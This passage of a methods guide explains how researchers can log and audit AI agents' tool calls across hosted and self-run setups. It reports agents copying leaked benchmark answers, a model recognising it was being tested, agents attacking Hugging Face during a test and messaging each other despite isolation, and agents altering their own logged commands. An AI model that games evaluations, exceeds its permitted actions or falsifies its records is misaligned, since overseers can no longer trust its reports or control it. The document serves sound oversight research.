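The study also gives a rough idea of how often cited pages fail to load when someone returns to them. To score the answers, an automated judge opened the addresses each model cited. It labelled an answer unverifiable if every cited page failed to load for reasons such as a timeout or bot blocking. The share of unverifiable answers ranged from 3.56% for GPT-5.4 to 10.99% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A human reviewer checked 946 answers and labelled 49 unverifiable. The judge had labelled 52 of the same answers unverifiable, including 46 of the reviewer's 49.

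These rates count only pages that failed to load. They don't measure how fast web pages disappear, because the models cited different sites and some pages may have been hard to reach from the start. If a page loads but its text has changed, the change is harder to notice, and a judge may mark a correct answer wrong or an incorrect one right. Liu and colleagues warn that anyone who repeats the check on the live web may find pages changed, redirected, removed or blocked.

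### What search logs have revealed

Researchers can find a serious flaw in an experiment from just a list of the addresses an agent retrieved. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent with web access takes a test whose answers are online. They gave three of Perplexity's search agents questions from Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (difficult science questions). They logged every address the agents retrieved and flagged any that contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Hugging Face is a website where people share models and datasets, including copies of benchmarks with their answers.

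On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% for GPQA. In some runs, the agent wrote that it had found the answer in the dataset and then used that answer instead of its own calculation.

The affected questions might have been easier anyway, so a flagged address doesn't prove that the leak changed the score. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, a leak affecting 3.4% of the questions would raise the overall score by about half a point. That matters only when two agents' scores are very close, but the estimate covers leaks from only one website.

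The result does not apply to every agent. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Anyone who repeats the searches or copies the pages now may not find what the agents found in 2025, because the researchers asked for several of the leaked datasets to be removed or restricted. The team released its complete logs, which may be the best remaining evidence.

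Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, showed that a list of addresses can miss whether a page contained a benchmark question or its answer. They studied six medical benchmarks, mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and page visits they could inspect in full. They distinguished between suspicious addresses, pages that contained the question, and pages that contained both the question and its answer.

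Suspicious web addresses were a poor guide to inflated scores. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent was right 88.0% of the time when such an address appeared and 92.8% when none did. Leaked answers had a much clearer effect. On MedMCQA, another exam benchmark, the agent's provisional answer was correct in 19% of cases at the step when it retrieved a page containing the answer, and in 79% one step later. The agent found answers online to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions. The researchers needed the page text to distinguish these cases from harmless visits to an exam website.

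Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination can raise scores by up to 4%. This matches the gap on a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions without a suspicious address. But the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers could account for at most two percentage points of the gap. The rest may come from differences in question difficulty, which the researchers assumed to be comparable.

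The researchers had much less data on commercial agents. Gemini Deep Research provided its final answers, summaries and a list of visited addresses, so they matched the questions against the content of those pages and checked by hand for exposed answers. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, the agent had visited a page with both the question and the answer. Its accuracy was 99% with web search and 97% without it, so it could already answer nearly all of these questions. The visits therefore show that the benchmark is badly exposed online, but not that Gemini relied on the leaked answers.

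An agent can also work out that it is taking a test. In 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had recognised BrowseComp during an evaluation. Checking the search results for leaked answers would miss this if the model never found any. Queries that name a benchmark or ask for an answer key would be an earlier sign, so researchers should keep every query, including those that returned nothing useful. OpenAI sometimes omits queries, which is a limitation because the missing query may be the one that shows the model had recognised the test.

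## Recording hosted code execution and managed sessions

Hosted code execution leaves a much more readable record than hosted search. The model writes its code in plain text, and the researcher can retrieve the program's printed output, any error messages and the files it saved. A researcher who supplied the data can also run the same code on their own computer and examine every intermediate step, which they can't do with an encrypted search result. But the record covers only what leaves the container, so it omits much of what happens inside.

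### What leaves the container

Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lets Claude run Bash commands and work with files in a Linux container. For each command, the response contains the command, its printed output, its error output and a return code, which is 0 if the command succeeded. The response also contains the full text of any file Claude creates directly and the changed lines of any file Claude edits.

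Suppose an agent has to total a company's sales from a spreadsheet. It writes a script that wrongly skips every row without a date, then runs it with `python total.py`, which prints a total and exits with code 0. The error is visible only in the record of the file's creation, so a log that keeps commands and output but drops file operations would not show it.

If the script also writes the skipped rows to a temporary file, that file stays in the container. Anthropic gives each Bash command a new, empty directory, `$OUTPUT_DIR`, and returns only the files at its top level when the command finishes. Claude doesn't receive the list of returned files, so its answer may mention a file that the researcher never gets. Anthropic suggests prompting Claude to copy the file to `$OUTPUT_DIR` and list the directory in the same command to confirm that the file is there.

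OpenAI has two hosted tools for running code. *Code Interpreter* runs Python, and the hosted shell runs any command. OpenAI records each shell run as two items, one with the commands and one with the printed output, the error output and either an exit code or a timeout. For both tools, the researcher's program can list and download the container's files without involving the model.

Long output can be missing from either provider's results. An OpenAI shell call includes a maximum output length, which is 4,096 in the documentation's example. Anthropic returns an error if a command's output is too large.

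Neither company describes a way to record system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Researchers also can't download the machine image, the complete installed system that the container starts from. They can run a command that prints the Python version and installed packages, but that only describes the system. In the newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Python variables can persist from one request to the next, but their values appear in the log only if the code prints or saves them.

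### Limits, network access and expiry

| | Anthropic code execution | OpenAI code interpreter and hosted shell |
|---|---|---|
| Files the researcher can get | Top level of `$OUTPUT_DIR` | Container files by listing and download; for the shell, under `/mnt/data` |
| Internet access | None | Off by default; approved domains only |
| Memory | 5 GiB | 1 GB by default, up to 64 GB |
| Expiry | 30 days after creation | After 20 minutes without use |

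The difference in expiry matters most for unattended experiments. If a batch of runs at OpenAI finishes at 2 a.m. and the researcher arrives at 9 a.m., any files the program didn't download are permanently lost. But any operation on a container resets its 20-minute expiry timer, so a program that checks the container every ten minutes can keep it from expiring until someone has inspected it.

Anthropic's containers expire 30 days after they are created, regardless of use. After about five idle minutes, Anthropic saves the container's state and restores it when a later request includes the container's identifier. The `expires_at` field in the response gives a shorter, rolling time instead of the 30-day limit, so researchers should record the creation date themselves.

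A request that leaves out the identifier gets a new, empty container. This can easily happen when Anthropic pauses a long turn and the researcher's program sends the response back without the identifier. The agent then looks for files that no longer exist, and a mistake in the researcher's code may look like a mistake by the model.

If a researcher gives an OpenAI container internet access, the agent can download a web page with an ordinary command, and the download won't appear in the web search log. Anyone checking a run for leaked benchmark answers therefore has to read the commands as well as the search log.

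The newer versions of Anthropic's web search and web fetch start a container automatically. If the agent also has a shell on the researcher's machine, it works with two computers that share no files. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes uses the wrong one, so researchers should log where each command ran.

OpenAI's hosted shell currently runs on Debian 12, a version of Linux, but OpenAI warns that this may change. The 21 May 2026 version of Anthropic's code execution tool uses the same runtime as the 20 January version, but its description now mentions a 90-second limit on some Python code. Claude may write different code as a result.

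### Saving everything in time

1. Before the experiment, send a request that prints the operating system, the Python version and the installed packages. Save the answer with the tool's identifier, and repeat the request on each day of the experiment.

2. Tell the agent where to save its files and have it list that folder afterwards. Use the same wording in every run, because these instructions may affect how the agent works.

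3. Save the container's identifier with each raw response. At OpenAI, request the code interpreter's output, which the response otherwise omits.

4. Download each file as soon as it appears and calculate its hash. Anthropic adds a signed label to supported images, video and audio, so their hashes won't match those of the copies inside the container. It doesn't add the label to text files, PDFs or office documents.

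5. After the run, start a new conversation that uses the same container. Ask the model to list the remaining files and pack them into an archive in the folder for downloads. Keep this conversation separate from the record of the run, and read the commands to check that the model didn't skip a folder.

6. Download and open the archive before the container expires.

The fifth step relies on the model to pack the archive, but both providers let a new request use an existing container, so this step adds nothing to the original conversation. The archive shows the container only as it was at the end, so it won't include temporary files that a script created and then deleted. A researcher who needs those files, or the system calls, has to run the code on their own machine.

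### Events, items and traces at OpenAI

In the setups described so far, the researcher's own program sends every request and receives every response. In a managed session, the provider also runs this loop of requests and responses. OpenAI's Agents API does this with the harness of Codex, its coding agent. A harness is the program that carries out a model's tool calls and manages the text the model reads. OpenAI's harness can also start subagents, which each take on part of the task.

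The researcher starts a turn of work by sending a message, and can then follow the turn through events, items and traces. Events arrive live and show, for example, that the turn has started or that the agent has produced more text. Items are the saved inputs and outputs, which the researcher can retrieve later. A trace arranges the steps of one turn by agent and gives each step's recorded input, output, duration and status.

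OpenAI's *Tracing* shows an example of a recorded session with one turn, which took 1 minute 37 seconds. The trace contains 3 agent spans (a span is one recorded step), 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The agents are a root agent, which received the user's message, and two subagents that it started.

Six of the ten tool calls only coordinated the agents. Two started the subagents, three waited for them and one sent input to an agent. The other four ran a command, fetched two documents from the note-taking service Notion and called a demonstration tool. A researcher who measured how much information the agent gathered by counting tool calls would overstate it more than twofold.

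The example also shows why researchers should log subagents as well as the root agent. One subagent fetched both documents and used 89,971 of the session's 252,468 tokens. If a false claim had come from one of those documents, the researcher would need the subagent's part of the trace to find it.

The trace stores results from MCP servers in the `output` field of the call, and the separate result panel can be empty. In the example, a program that read only that panel would record the document fetches and the demonstration call as returning nothing.

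OpenAI builds the trace after the turn ends, and the agent's answer can arrive before the trace is ready. An export includes only the traces that exist at that moment and delivers them in pages. A program that exports as soon as it has the answer may save an incomplete record. It should wait, request every page and check that each turn has a trace. Tracing is on by default, but researchers can download traces through the API only if their organisation has export enabled.

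According to OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, the API doesn't indicate whether it has cut a command's output short, so a record of 200 lines may come from a command that printed 2,000. Researchers can tell the agent to save long output to a file as well, though this changes the task slightly. Token counts may also be missing at first or change later, and a blank count means the number is unknown, not zero.

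OpenAI's harness also summarises earlier work when it needs to manage the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. If the agent ignores a warning it read in a document an hour earlier, the saved items may include the whole document, but the model may have been working from a summary that left the warning out. OpenAI's tracing guide describes spans for agents, model responses and tool calls, but none for these summaries. Short tasks are less likely to trigger a summary, so they are safer for experiments on how an agent uses what it has read.

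The container in a managed session also follows different rules from those in the table above. OpenAI turns on internet access by default, so researchers who want an offline run have to disable it. When a turn finishes, OpenAI publishes the files in `/workspace/outputs` as immutable copies that remain available after the container expires. The container persists between turns, but OpenAI may delete it after an hour without activity or automatic keep-alive signals. Researchers can connect their own container instead, but OpenAI still runs the loop.

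A completed turn doesn't mean that every tool worked. Researchers who count failures need to check the status of each call.

### The equivalent records at Anthropic

The main record in Anthropic's service, Claude Managed Agents, is a list of events. Anthropic's *Session event stream* explains that a live stream contains only events that occur after it opens, so the researcher's program should open the stream before sending the task. If the connection drops, the program can open a new stream, request the full history and use the event identifiers to remove duplicates.

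The event history is available until someone deletes the session. Researchers can filter it by event type, such as tool calls and results. Each event includes the time the system finished processing it. When the session goes idle, Anthropic saves the container's complete state, including installed packages and any files the agent created.

Anthropic also has a viewer that requires no code. *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a transcript that contains the model's thinking and the inputs and results of its tool calls, and researchers can download it as JSON. The viewer shows each agent's activity separately, lists the output files and shows any changes the session made to the agent's stored memories. Researchers who want traces can set up OpenTelemetry, a common format that OpenAI's exports also use.

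When Anthropic summarises a session's earlier text, the session history includes a timestamped event. Anthropic also records the messages that agents send each other. A researcher can therefore check whether an agent ignored a warning before or after a summary, even without knowing what the summary contained.

Anthropic's record also has gaps. Anthropic's *Stream Events* explains that a model request produces no final event if an error or interruption ends it early. Researchers may have seen part of the text in a live preview, but previews are optional and Anthropic doesn't guarantee that every piece will arrive. Researchers who interrupt agents on purpose should turn on previews and save them. The usage totals don't include web fetches, and the field for them always shows 0, so researchers should count fetches in the event history.

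With either service, the researcher relies on the provider's record of what the agent did. They can check part of that record by giving the agent a tool that runs on their own computer, logging the calls to it, and comparing that log with the provider's record. If a call is missing from the provider's record or has different inputs there, they have more reason to doubt the rest of the record. A perfect match is weaker evidence about the rest, since it covers only the calls that reached the researcher's computer.

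### Records that only the provider holds

Answering some questions requires data that no API customer can get, such as the full text of a model's reasoning. An investigation in the summer of 2026 gave outsiders an unusually close look at such data. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the website Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done.

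Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their two main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, which included the agents' raw reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The investigators needed the messages as well as the transcripts because a transcript of one agent's run could show only part of this communication.

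The investigators originally had two days on site. They returned once to run more experiments and ask how OpenAI had built the datasets, and again because OpenAI had offered a fuller set of transcripts. Even with this access, the data was still missing a small fraction of the agents' activity. There was also too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

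Some of the transcripts were also partly false, because the agents had looked for and found ways to alter their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, some places showed a different command from the one that had run. All the cases the investigators saw were small, and they came from OpenAI's internal test system, so they don't show that agents can do the same in the containers that customers use. They are still a reason to compare a logged command with its effects, such as the files it should have created, when a conclusion depends on that command.

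OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they at least know about the redactions.

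Such access is unusual. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced longer arrangements.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact limited kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but can't reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for Anthropic's evaluators. Those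 at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI may show them, depending on the assessment, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different points in training. Each organisation has its own task. Apollo, for example, is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

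Apollo's terms limit what it can publish as well as what it can see. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

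Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's account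 of these limits comes from Apollo's announcement.

Researchers without such access who use the assessors' findings, for instance to support a claim about reasoning that the API hides, should also report which evidence the company removed or withheld, because they can't ask for the missing records themselves.

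## Running the tools yourself

A client-defined tool leaves a complete record only if the researcher's program writes one. With poor logging, an agent using a Bash tool can leave less evidence than a hosted search.

### The loop and its log

The pseudocode below runs an agent with client-defined tools. `snapshot` stands for any description of the tool's surroundings, such as a list of the files in a folder and their hashes.

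```
messages = [task]
repeat up to max_steps:
    request = model, settings, tool definitions, messages
    save(request)
    response = call_api(request)
    save(response)
    append response to messages
    if response contains no tool calls: stop

    for each call in response:
        before   = snapshot()
        started  = now()
        raw      = run_tool(call.name, call.input)    # errors count as results
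        finished = now()
        after    = snapshot()
        shown    = shorten(raw)
        write_entry(call, raw, shown, before, after, started, finished)
    append each shown result, with its call's identifier, to messages
```

The program saves each response before it runs any tool, so if a tool crashes the program, the call that caused the crash is already on disk. `save` should write the messages out as text, because if the program only keeps a reference to the list in memory, a later edit to the list will change the record too.

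This loop runs one call at a time. Running several at once is faster, but a file that one call creates may then show up in another call's snapshot.

Take the agent from the previous section that totals a company's sales with a script that wrongly skips undated rows. The entry for that call might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Run, step and call identifier | Run 42, step 3, `toolu_abc123` |
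| Model | Exact identifier from the API's response, with all settings |
| Tool | `bash`, the version of its code, and a hash of its definition |
| Source of the result | Real execution |
| Exact input | `{"command": "python total.py"}` |
| Raw result | Exit code 0 and 61,204 characters of output |
| Text returned to the model | The last 8,000 characters, with a note that the start is missing |
| State before | Identifier of the system image; hashes of `sales.csv` and `total.py` |
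| State after | The same, plus a new file, `skipped.csv` |
| Start and end | 14:03:07.112 and 14:03:09.480 UTC |

In this example, only the state fields show that the script wrote some rows to a separate file. The hash of the definition matters because the model reads the tool's description, and rewording it may change when the model uses the tool, even if the code stays the same.

A hash shows that a file changed but not how, so the program should also keep a copy of each changed file. These copies don't capture processes that keep running or effects on other systems, such as an email the agent sent. If a result depends on what happened during a command, the researcher can run the command under `strace`, a Linux program that lists system calls. `strace` slows the command down, which can cause a timeout.

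### Real, stubbed and simulated results

`run_tool` can execute the call, look up a prepared answer, or use a second model to generate one, without changing the rest of the loop.

Real execution suits agents that write code, because researchers cannot prepare results for every program a model might write. The researcher needs a sandbox, since the code may delete files or contact other computers. Each run should start from the same system image and files.

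A stub can be as simple as Sethi and colleagues' lookups, which returned the same unusable result whatever the agent asked for. For most other purposes, a stub has to match the input against a table of prepared results, but models rarely phrase an input exactly as the researcher expected. If the table has an entry for "San Francisco" and the model asks for "San Francisco, CA", the stub needs a rule that treats them as the same place. When nothing matches, it's safest to stop the run and flag it, or to return the error that the real tool would give. If the stub instead fell back on 15 degrees for every city, the agent would get a believable report for the wrong place.

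Stubs are also awkward for tools whose results depend on earlier calls. If an agent saves a file and then opens it, a stub that returns the same text for every file won't return what the agent saved. In such cases, it's usually easier to let the agent use a real folder.

A simulated tool passes the call to a second model, which writes a plausible result. This helps when the researcher can't foresee the inputs, as when an agent can search a fictional company's email for any word. The second model needs the tool's description, the facts about the company, and every earlier call and result. Without them, it may invent an invoice in one search and leave it out of the next. Keeping the facts in a file and telling the model to use only those makes such contradictions less likely, but the file then has to cover whatever the agent looks for.

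When a second model simulates a tool's result, the log entry needs to include that model's identifier, prompt and complete output. Otherwise a researcher can't tell whether a change in behaviour came from the agent or the simulator. Researchers also need to test separately whether the simulated results are realistic.

Researchers can also combine these methods. Yang and colleagues ran real searches and had another model rewrite the results. An agent could have a real shell and a stubbed email account, which is sensible when researchers are testing whether it will send something harmful. The "source of the result" field in the log distinguishes real results from rewritten and stubbed ones.

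### Inspect

Researchers can use Inspect, an open-source framework, instead of writing the loop and the log themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops it with Meridian Labs. Inspect runs models and agents on sets of tasks, and each task is called a sample. UK AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation adopt Inspect's sandbox extensions for their own agent tests.

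Inspect writes a log for every evaluation. UK AISI's *Custom Agents* describes a transcript for each sample that lists the model calls, the tool calls and the activity inside them, and changes to Inspect's own data about the task. Those changes don't include the files a command altered. To record those files, a tool can take its own snapshot and add it to the transcript with `transcript().info()`.

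UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the individual fields, which cover most of the log entry above. A tool event has the function's name, its arguments, the result, any error, the time the call finished, and the working time, which leaves out certain waits. A model event has all the input messages, the tool definitions, the settings and the output. It also records whether the output came from a cache. This is worth checking when an experiment repeats each task to measure chance variation, because a cached answer isn't a new sample.

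According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default saves the raw provider request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. The `--log-model-api` option saves them all. With or without this option, Inspect logs request identifiers for several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, except in batch mode, so a researcher can ask the provider about a particular call. Inspect also stores large content once, as attachments, and leaves references to it elsewhere. A script that reads the events directly has to resolve these references or it will miss the text.

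UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that a tool's own code runs in Inspect's main process, and only the commands it sends through `sandbox()` run in the container. Inspect's automatic Docker configuration blocks network access from the container. If a researcher supplies a custom Compose file instead, the container has internet access unless the file includes `network_mode: none`. Even with that line, a web search tool still works, because it runs outside the container.

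Three more sandbox settings affect whether a run is repeatable:

- Inspect's default image, `python:3.12-bookworm`, can change when its publisher releases an update. Adding the image's digest to the configuration fixes the exact version.
- When a command times out, a sandbox may retry it up to twice. If the command adds a row to a file, the file may end up with too many rows. A custom tool can ask for no retries with `timeout_retry=False`.
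- Inspect deletes the containers when a task ends. With `--no-sandbox-cleanup`, it keeps them, and the researcher can open a shell inside one and look around.

Inspect also makes it easy to use a hosted tool by accident. According to UK AISI's *Standard Tools*, `web_search()` without arguments uses the hosted search of the model's provider, which would confound a comparison of Claude and GPT. `web_search("tavily")` sends every model's queries to the same service. If researchers choose Google's Programmable Search Engine instead, the model under test is also used by default to filter results for relevance, so two models may receive different pages for the same query.

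Similarly, `code_execution()` runs code on the provider's servers where the provider supports it, while `python()` runs it in the researcher's sandbox. Setting `providers={"openai": False}` in `code_execution()` makes OpenAI's models use `python()` instead. Inspect's text editor and memory tools run on the researcher's side, but for Claude models they automatically use Anthropic's definitions. Claude and GPT may therefore receive different descriptions of a tool that does the same thing for both.

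A stub takes the same form as any other custom tool. This one always fails:

```python
@tool
def account_balance():
    async def execute(account: str):
        """Look up the balance of an account.

        Args:
            account: Account number.
        """
        raise ToolError("Database unavailable")
    return execute
```

Inspect builds the model's description of the tool from the comment in triple quotation marks, so a comment such as "Fake lookup for the failure condition" would reach the model. UK AISI's *Custom Tools* lists the errors that Inspect reports to the model, including `ToolError`, timeouts and missing permissions. An unexpected error, such as a lost connection to a remote service, ends the sample instead. A stub that raises the wrong kind of error would therefore stop the run before the model could respond to the simulated failure.

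When a model simulates a tool, Inspect labels each model call with its origin. It marks calls made inside a tool as `tool`, which separates the simulator's output from the agent's turns. Researchers who use a second model outside a tool, for instance to play the user, must mark those calls as `environment` themselves.

Inspect is updated often, and some updates affect what it records. The newest release in UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) is version 0.3.287, of 31 October. Version 0.3.284, released six days earlier, fixed a fault that let logged model inputs change when an agent later edited a message. Version 0.3.286 fixed a fault that let an agent's commands bypass the transcript. Researchers should save the Inspect version with each run and avoid upgrading during an experiment. Results that depend on exact inputs in logs from before version 0.3.284 are worth rechecking.

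### Programmatic tool calling

Even when the researcher runs the tool, its output may not reach the model. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives an example in which a user asks for sales data from the West, East and Central regions, and asks which region had the highest revenue. The researcher has defined a tool, `query_database`, that takes a database query and returns rows.

With direct calls, Claude would request the queries and read all the rows. With programmatic tool calling, Claude writes a Python script that uses `query_database` as a function, and the script runs in Anthropic's container. The script pauses at each query, and the API sends the researcher's program what looks like an ordinary tool call. The program runs the query and returns the rows to the script, which then continues. The script might add up the revenue in each region and print one line with the region that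 has the highest total and the amount, in which case Claude reads only that line.

So the researcher fully controls what the tool returns, but model-written code determines how much of it reaches the model. Another of Anthropic's examples asks for the five customers who spent the most, and the script sorts the rows and prints the top five in full. If the researcher had added a field to every row warning that the figures were provisional, the warning would have reached Claude in those five rows. But if the script had printed only names and totals, the warning would not have reached Claude, and an experimenter looking at the rows the tool returned might conclude that the model had ignored it.

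The script also receives any error message the tool returns and may handle it without printing anything. The results of an experiment on how honestly a model reports failures would then depend partly on how the model writes error-handling code.

The response still contains the script and, once the script finishes, its printed output. The researcher has already saved the rows, so they can rerun the script with a stub that returns them. The log entry should include the call's `caller` field, which is `direct` if no script made the call.

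To get direct calls, researchers can set `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]` in the tool's definition or leave the field out, since direct is the default. Anthropic describes this setting as guiding Claude, so it's worth checking in the log that every `caller` field is `direct`. Two other controls also require direct calls. Researchers can't use `tool_choice` to force a call to a tool that only code may call, and the setting that limits the model to one call at a time doesn't work with programmatic calling. OpenAI's managed sessions have their own version of programmatic calling, which OpenAI's example includes as an entry in the agent's list of tools. Leaving out that entry should prevent programmatic calls, and researchers can check the trace to confirm that it did.

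Forcing direct calls can cost more than allowing programmatic ones. In Anthropic's internal tests on an agent with 75 project-management tools, programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy, so switching to direct calls would increase them by about 61%. On τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks for airlines, shops and telecoms companies, scores also stayed the same, but programmatic calling cost about 8% more. Each turn involved only one or two calls in sequence, so the script saved little and added some overhead.

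These results are reassuring for a researcher who wants to switch the feature off, at least outside web search, where a similar technique, dynamic filtering, raised scores. But they only cover accuracy. A model that reads 500 rows may be more likely to notice a suspicious one than a model that reads only a total, and neither test measured that.

Researchers who want a complete record of programmatic calling can also implement it themselves. They give the model a code tool that runs on their own computer and make the other tools available there as functions. The script, its inputs and its printed output then all stay on that computer. Anthropic warns that the simple version runs untrusted code outside a sandbox. The safer version runs the code in a sandbox and needs a way for the code to call tools outside it. Anthropic describes this version as complex to build and maintain.

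### Tool servers

When an agent uses a tool on a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, the program that connects to the server determines who can record the calls.

If the researcher's program connects to the MCP server, it gets the server's list of tools, passes their definitions to the model and forwards each call. Everything goes through the usual loop, so the log can include everything except what happens inside the server. If the provider connects instead, as with Anthropic's MCP connector, the calls go directly from the provider's machines to the server. A researcher who owns the server can still log and change what it returns, but the server normally receives only the call, so the record of the rest of the run has to come from the API's response. If someone else runs the server, the researcher has only that response.

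Inspect supports both arrangements. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool*, Inspect can start a server on the researcher's computer or in a sandbox, or connect to one at a web address. For a server at a web address, the default setting, `execution="local"`, keeps the calls in Inspect, while `"remote"` hands them to OpenAI or Anthropic. Since early October 2026, Inspect has rejected servers set to `"remote"` when the researcher has set rules for approving tool calls, because the provider would run the tools without waiting for approval.

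An outside server can also change its tools between runs. The model reads the tools' names and descriptions, so researchers should save the complete list at the start of each run and offer the model only the tools the experiment needs. Anthropic's connector version is in a request header rather than in the tool's identifier, so researchers should also log the headers.

### Self-hosted sandboxes and gateways

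In a managed session, the provider runs the loop, but commands can run on a computer that the researcher provides. OpenAI's Agents API supports this through its `self_hosted` environment type, which uses a working folder on that computer. The researcher can then take snapshots, record system calls and monitor network traffic.

OpenAI still runs the rest of the session. In its example of a self-hosted session, the agent also has hosted web search and may run up to four subagents at once. The searches leave no record on the researcher's computer, and when several subagents are running, it may be hard to tell which one changed a file. Researchers can match command times against OpenAI's trace to help with this, or turn subagents off to avoid the problem. Self-hosting also doesn't make the session eligible for OpenAI's option to retain no data, which matters if the researcher's data is confidential.

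A gateway is a program that receives requests meant for a model provider and passes them on, sometimes with changes. Researchers can use one to run a tool elsewhere without changing their own code. LiteLLM's *Swap OpenAI Code Interpreter for E2B/OpenSandbox* describes a gateway that accepts a normal request for OpenAI's code interpreter and runs the code in either E2B, a commercial sandbox service, or OpenSandbox, which runs on the researcher's own machines and blocks outgoing network traffic by default. The gateway creates a sandbox when the model calls the tool, returns the output to the model and deletes the sandbox at the end.

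This is convenient for a researcher whose experiment already uses the hosted tool and who wants to record more of it. But the model no longer gets the same tool, because the gateway rewrites the definition before the request reaches OpenAI. In one of OpenAI's two interfaces, the tool becomes an ordinary function called `litellm_code_execution`.

The gateway also returns results in a format compatible with OpenAI's, so the researcher's log may not show where the code ran. Researchers should record the gateway's settings and version. A test command that prints the computer's name and installed packages will confirm which sandbox is running the code. Researchers also have to copy any files they need out of the sandbox before the gateway deletes it.

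### Failures that look like model behaviour

Some faults in these arrangements produce logs that seem to show a confused or careless model.

An agent that creates a file and then can't find it may have confused Anthropic's hosted container with a shell on the researcher's machine. Anthropic recommends explaining in the system prompt that files and variables don't carry over between the two, and when to use each. These instructions should be the same in every condition of the experiment. If the task needs only one of the two environments, removing the other is more reliable. The same problem can occur with a single tool. UK AISI describes Inspect's hosted `code_execution()` as stateless, so a file from one call may be gone by the next.

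Duplicate calls are a common sign of a slow tool. In programmatic tool calling, the script raises a timeout error after waiting about four minutes for a result, and Claude typically makes the call again. In Anthropic's example of such a failure, the printed output is empty and the error output says there was no response after 270 seconds. The return code is still 0, which normally means success, so a log analysis that checks only return codes would miss the timeout.

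The first call may also have finished after the script gave up. If it placed an order or changed a database, the second call does so again, and the agent will appear in the log to have acted twice. The `expires_at` time in the response doesn't help, because it falls after the timeout. Researchers should set their own time limit for tools, safely below four minutes, and return an error when a tool reaches it. The timeout also affects experiments in which a person approves each call, because the person may take too long to respond.

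A third fault is harder to notice because the log looks complete. It contains the tool's full output, but the model read a shortened version. Suppose a program prints a warning in its first line and then thousands of lines of progress messages, and the shortened version omits the warning. The agent doesn't mention the warning, and the researcher, who can see it in the log, wrongly concludes that the agent ignored it.

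Inspect can shorten text in several places. When an output exceeds 10 MB, its built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 MB and still report success. The sandbox events in its log stop at 100 lines. Inspect also limits how much of a tool's result the model receives. A tool event has a field for the sizes before and after shortening, but UK AISI's description doesn't specify which version the `result` field contains. With the desktop control tool, the model sees only the latest screenshot by default.

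Pydantic's framework can cut a long tool result, have a model summarise it, or save it in full and let the agent read it piece by piece. The first two methods keep no copy of the full result. Instead, the framework adds a marker with an instruction to run the tool again if the model needs the rest, so a repeated call may mean only that the first result was too long.

In each case, researchers can see what text the model received by reading the messages in the next request the program sent to it. In Inspect, these messages are the input of the next model event. If the warning isn't in them, the agent didn't ignore it, because the model never received it. To test for the fault before an experiment, researchers can use a stub that returns a very long text with a different code word at the start, middle and end, then check which code words appear in the next request.

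## Changing what a tool returns

When the researcher's own program runs a tool, changing a result takes one line of code. Working out what the change did is harder, because an agent may behave differently on a second attempt even if nothing has changed.

### Branching from one tool result

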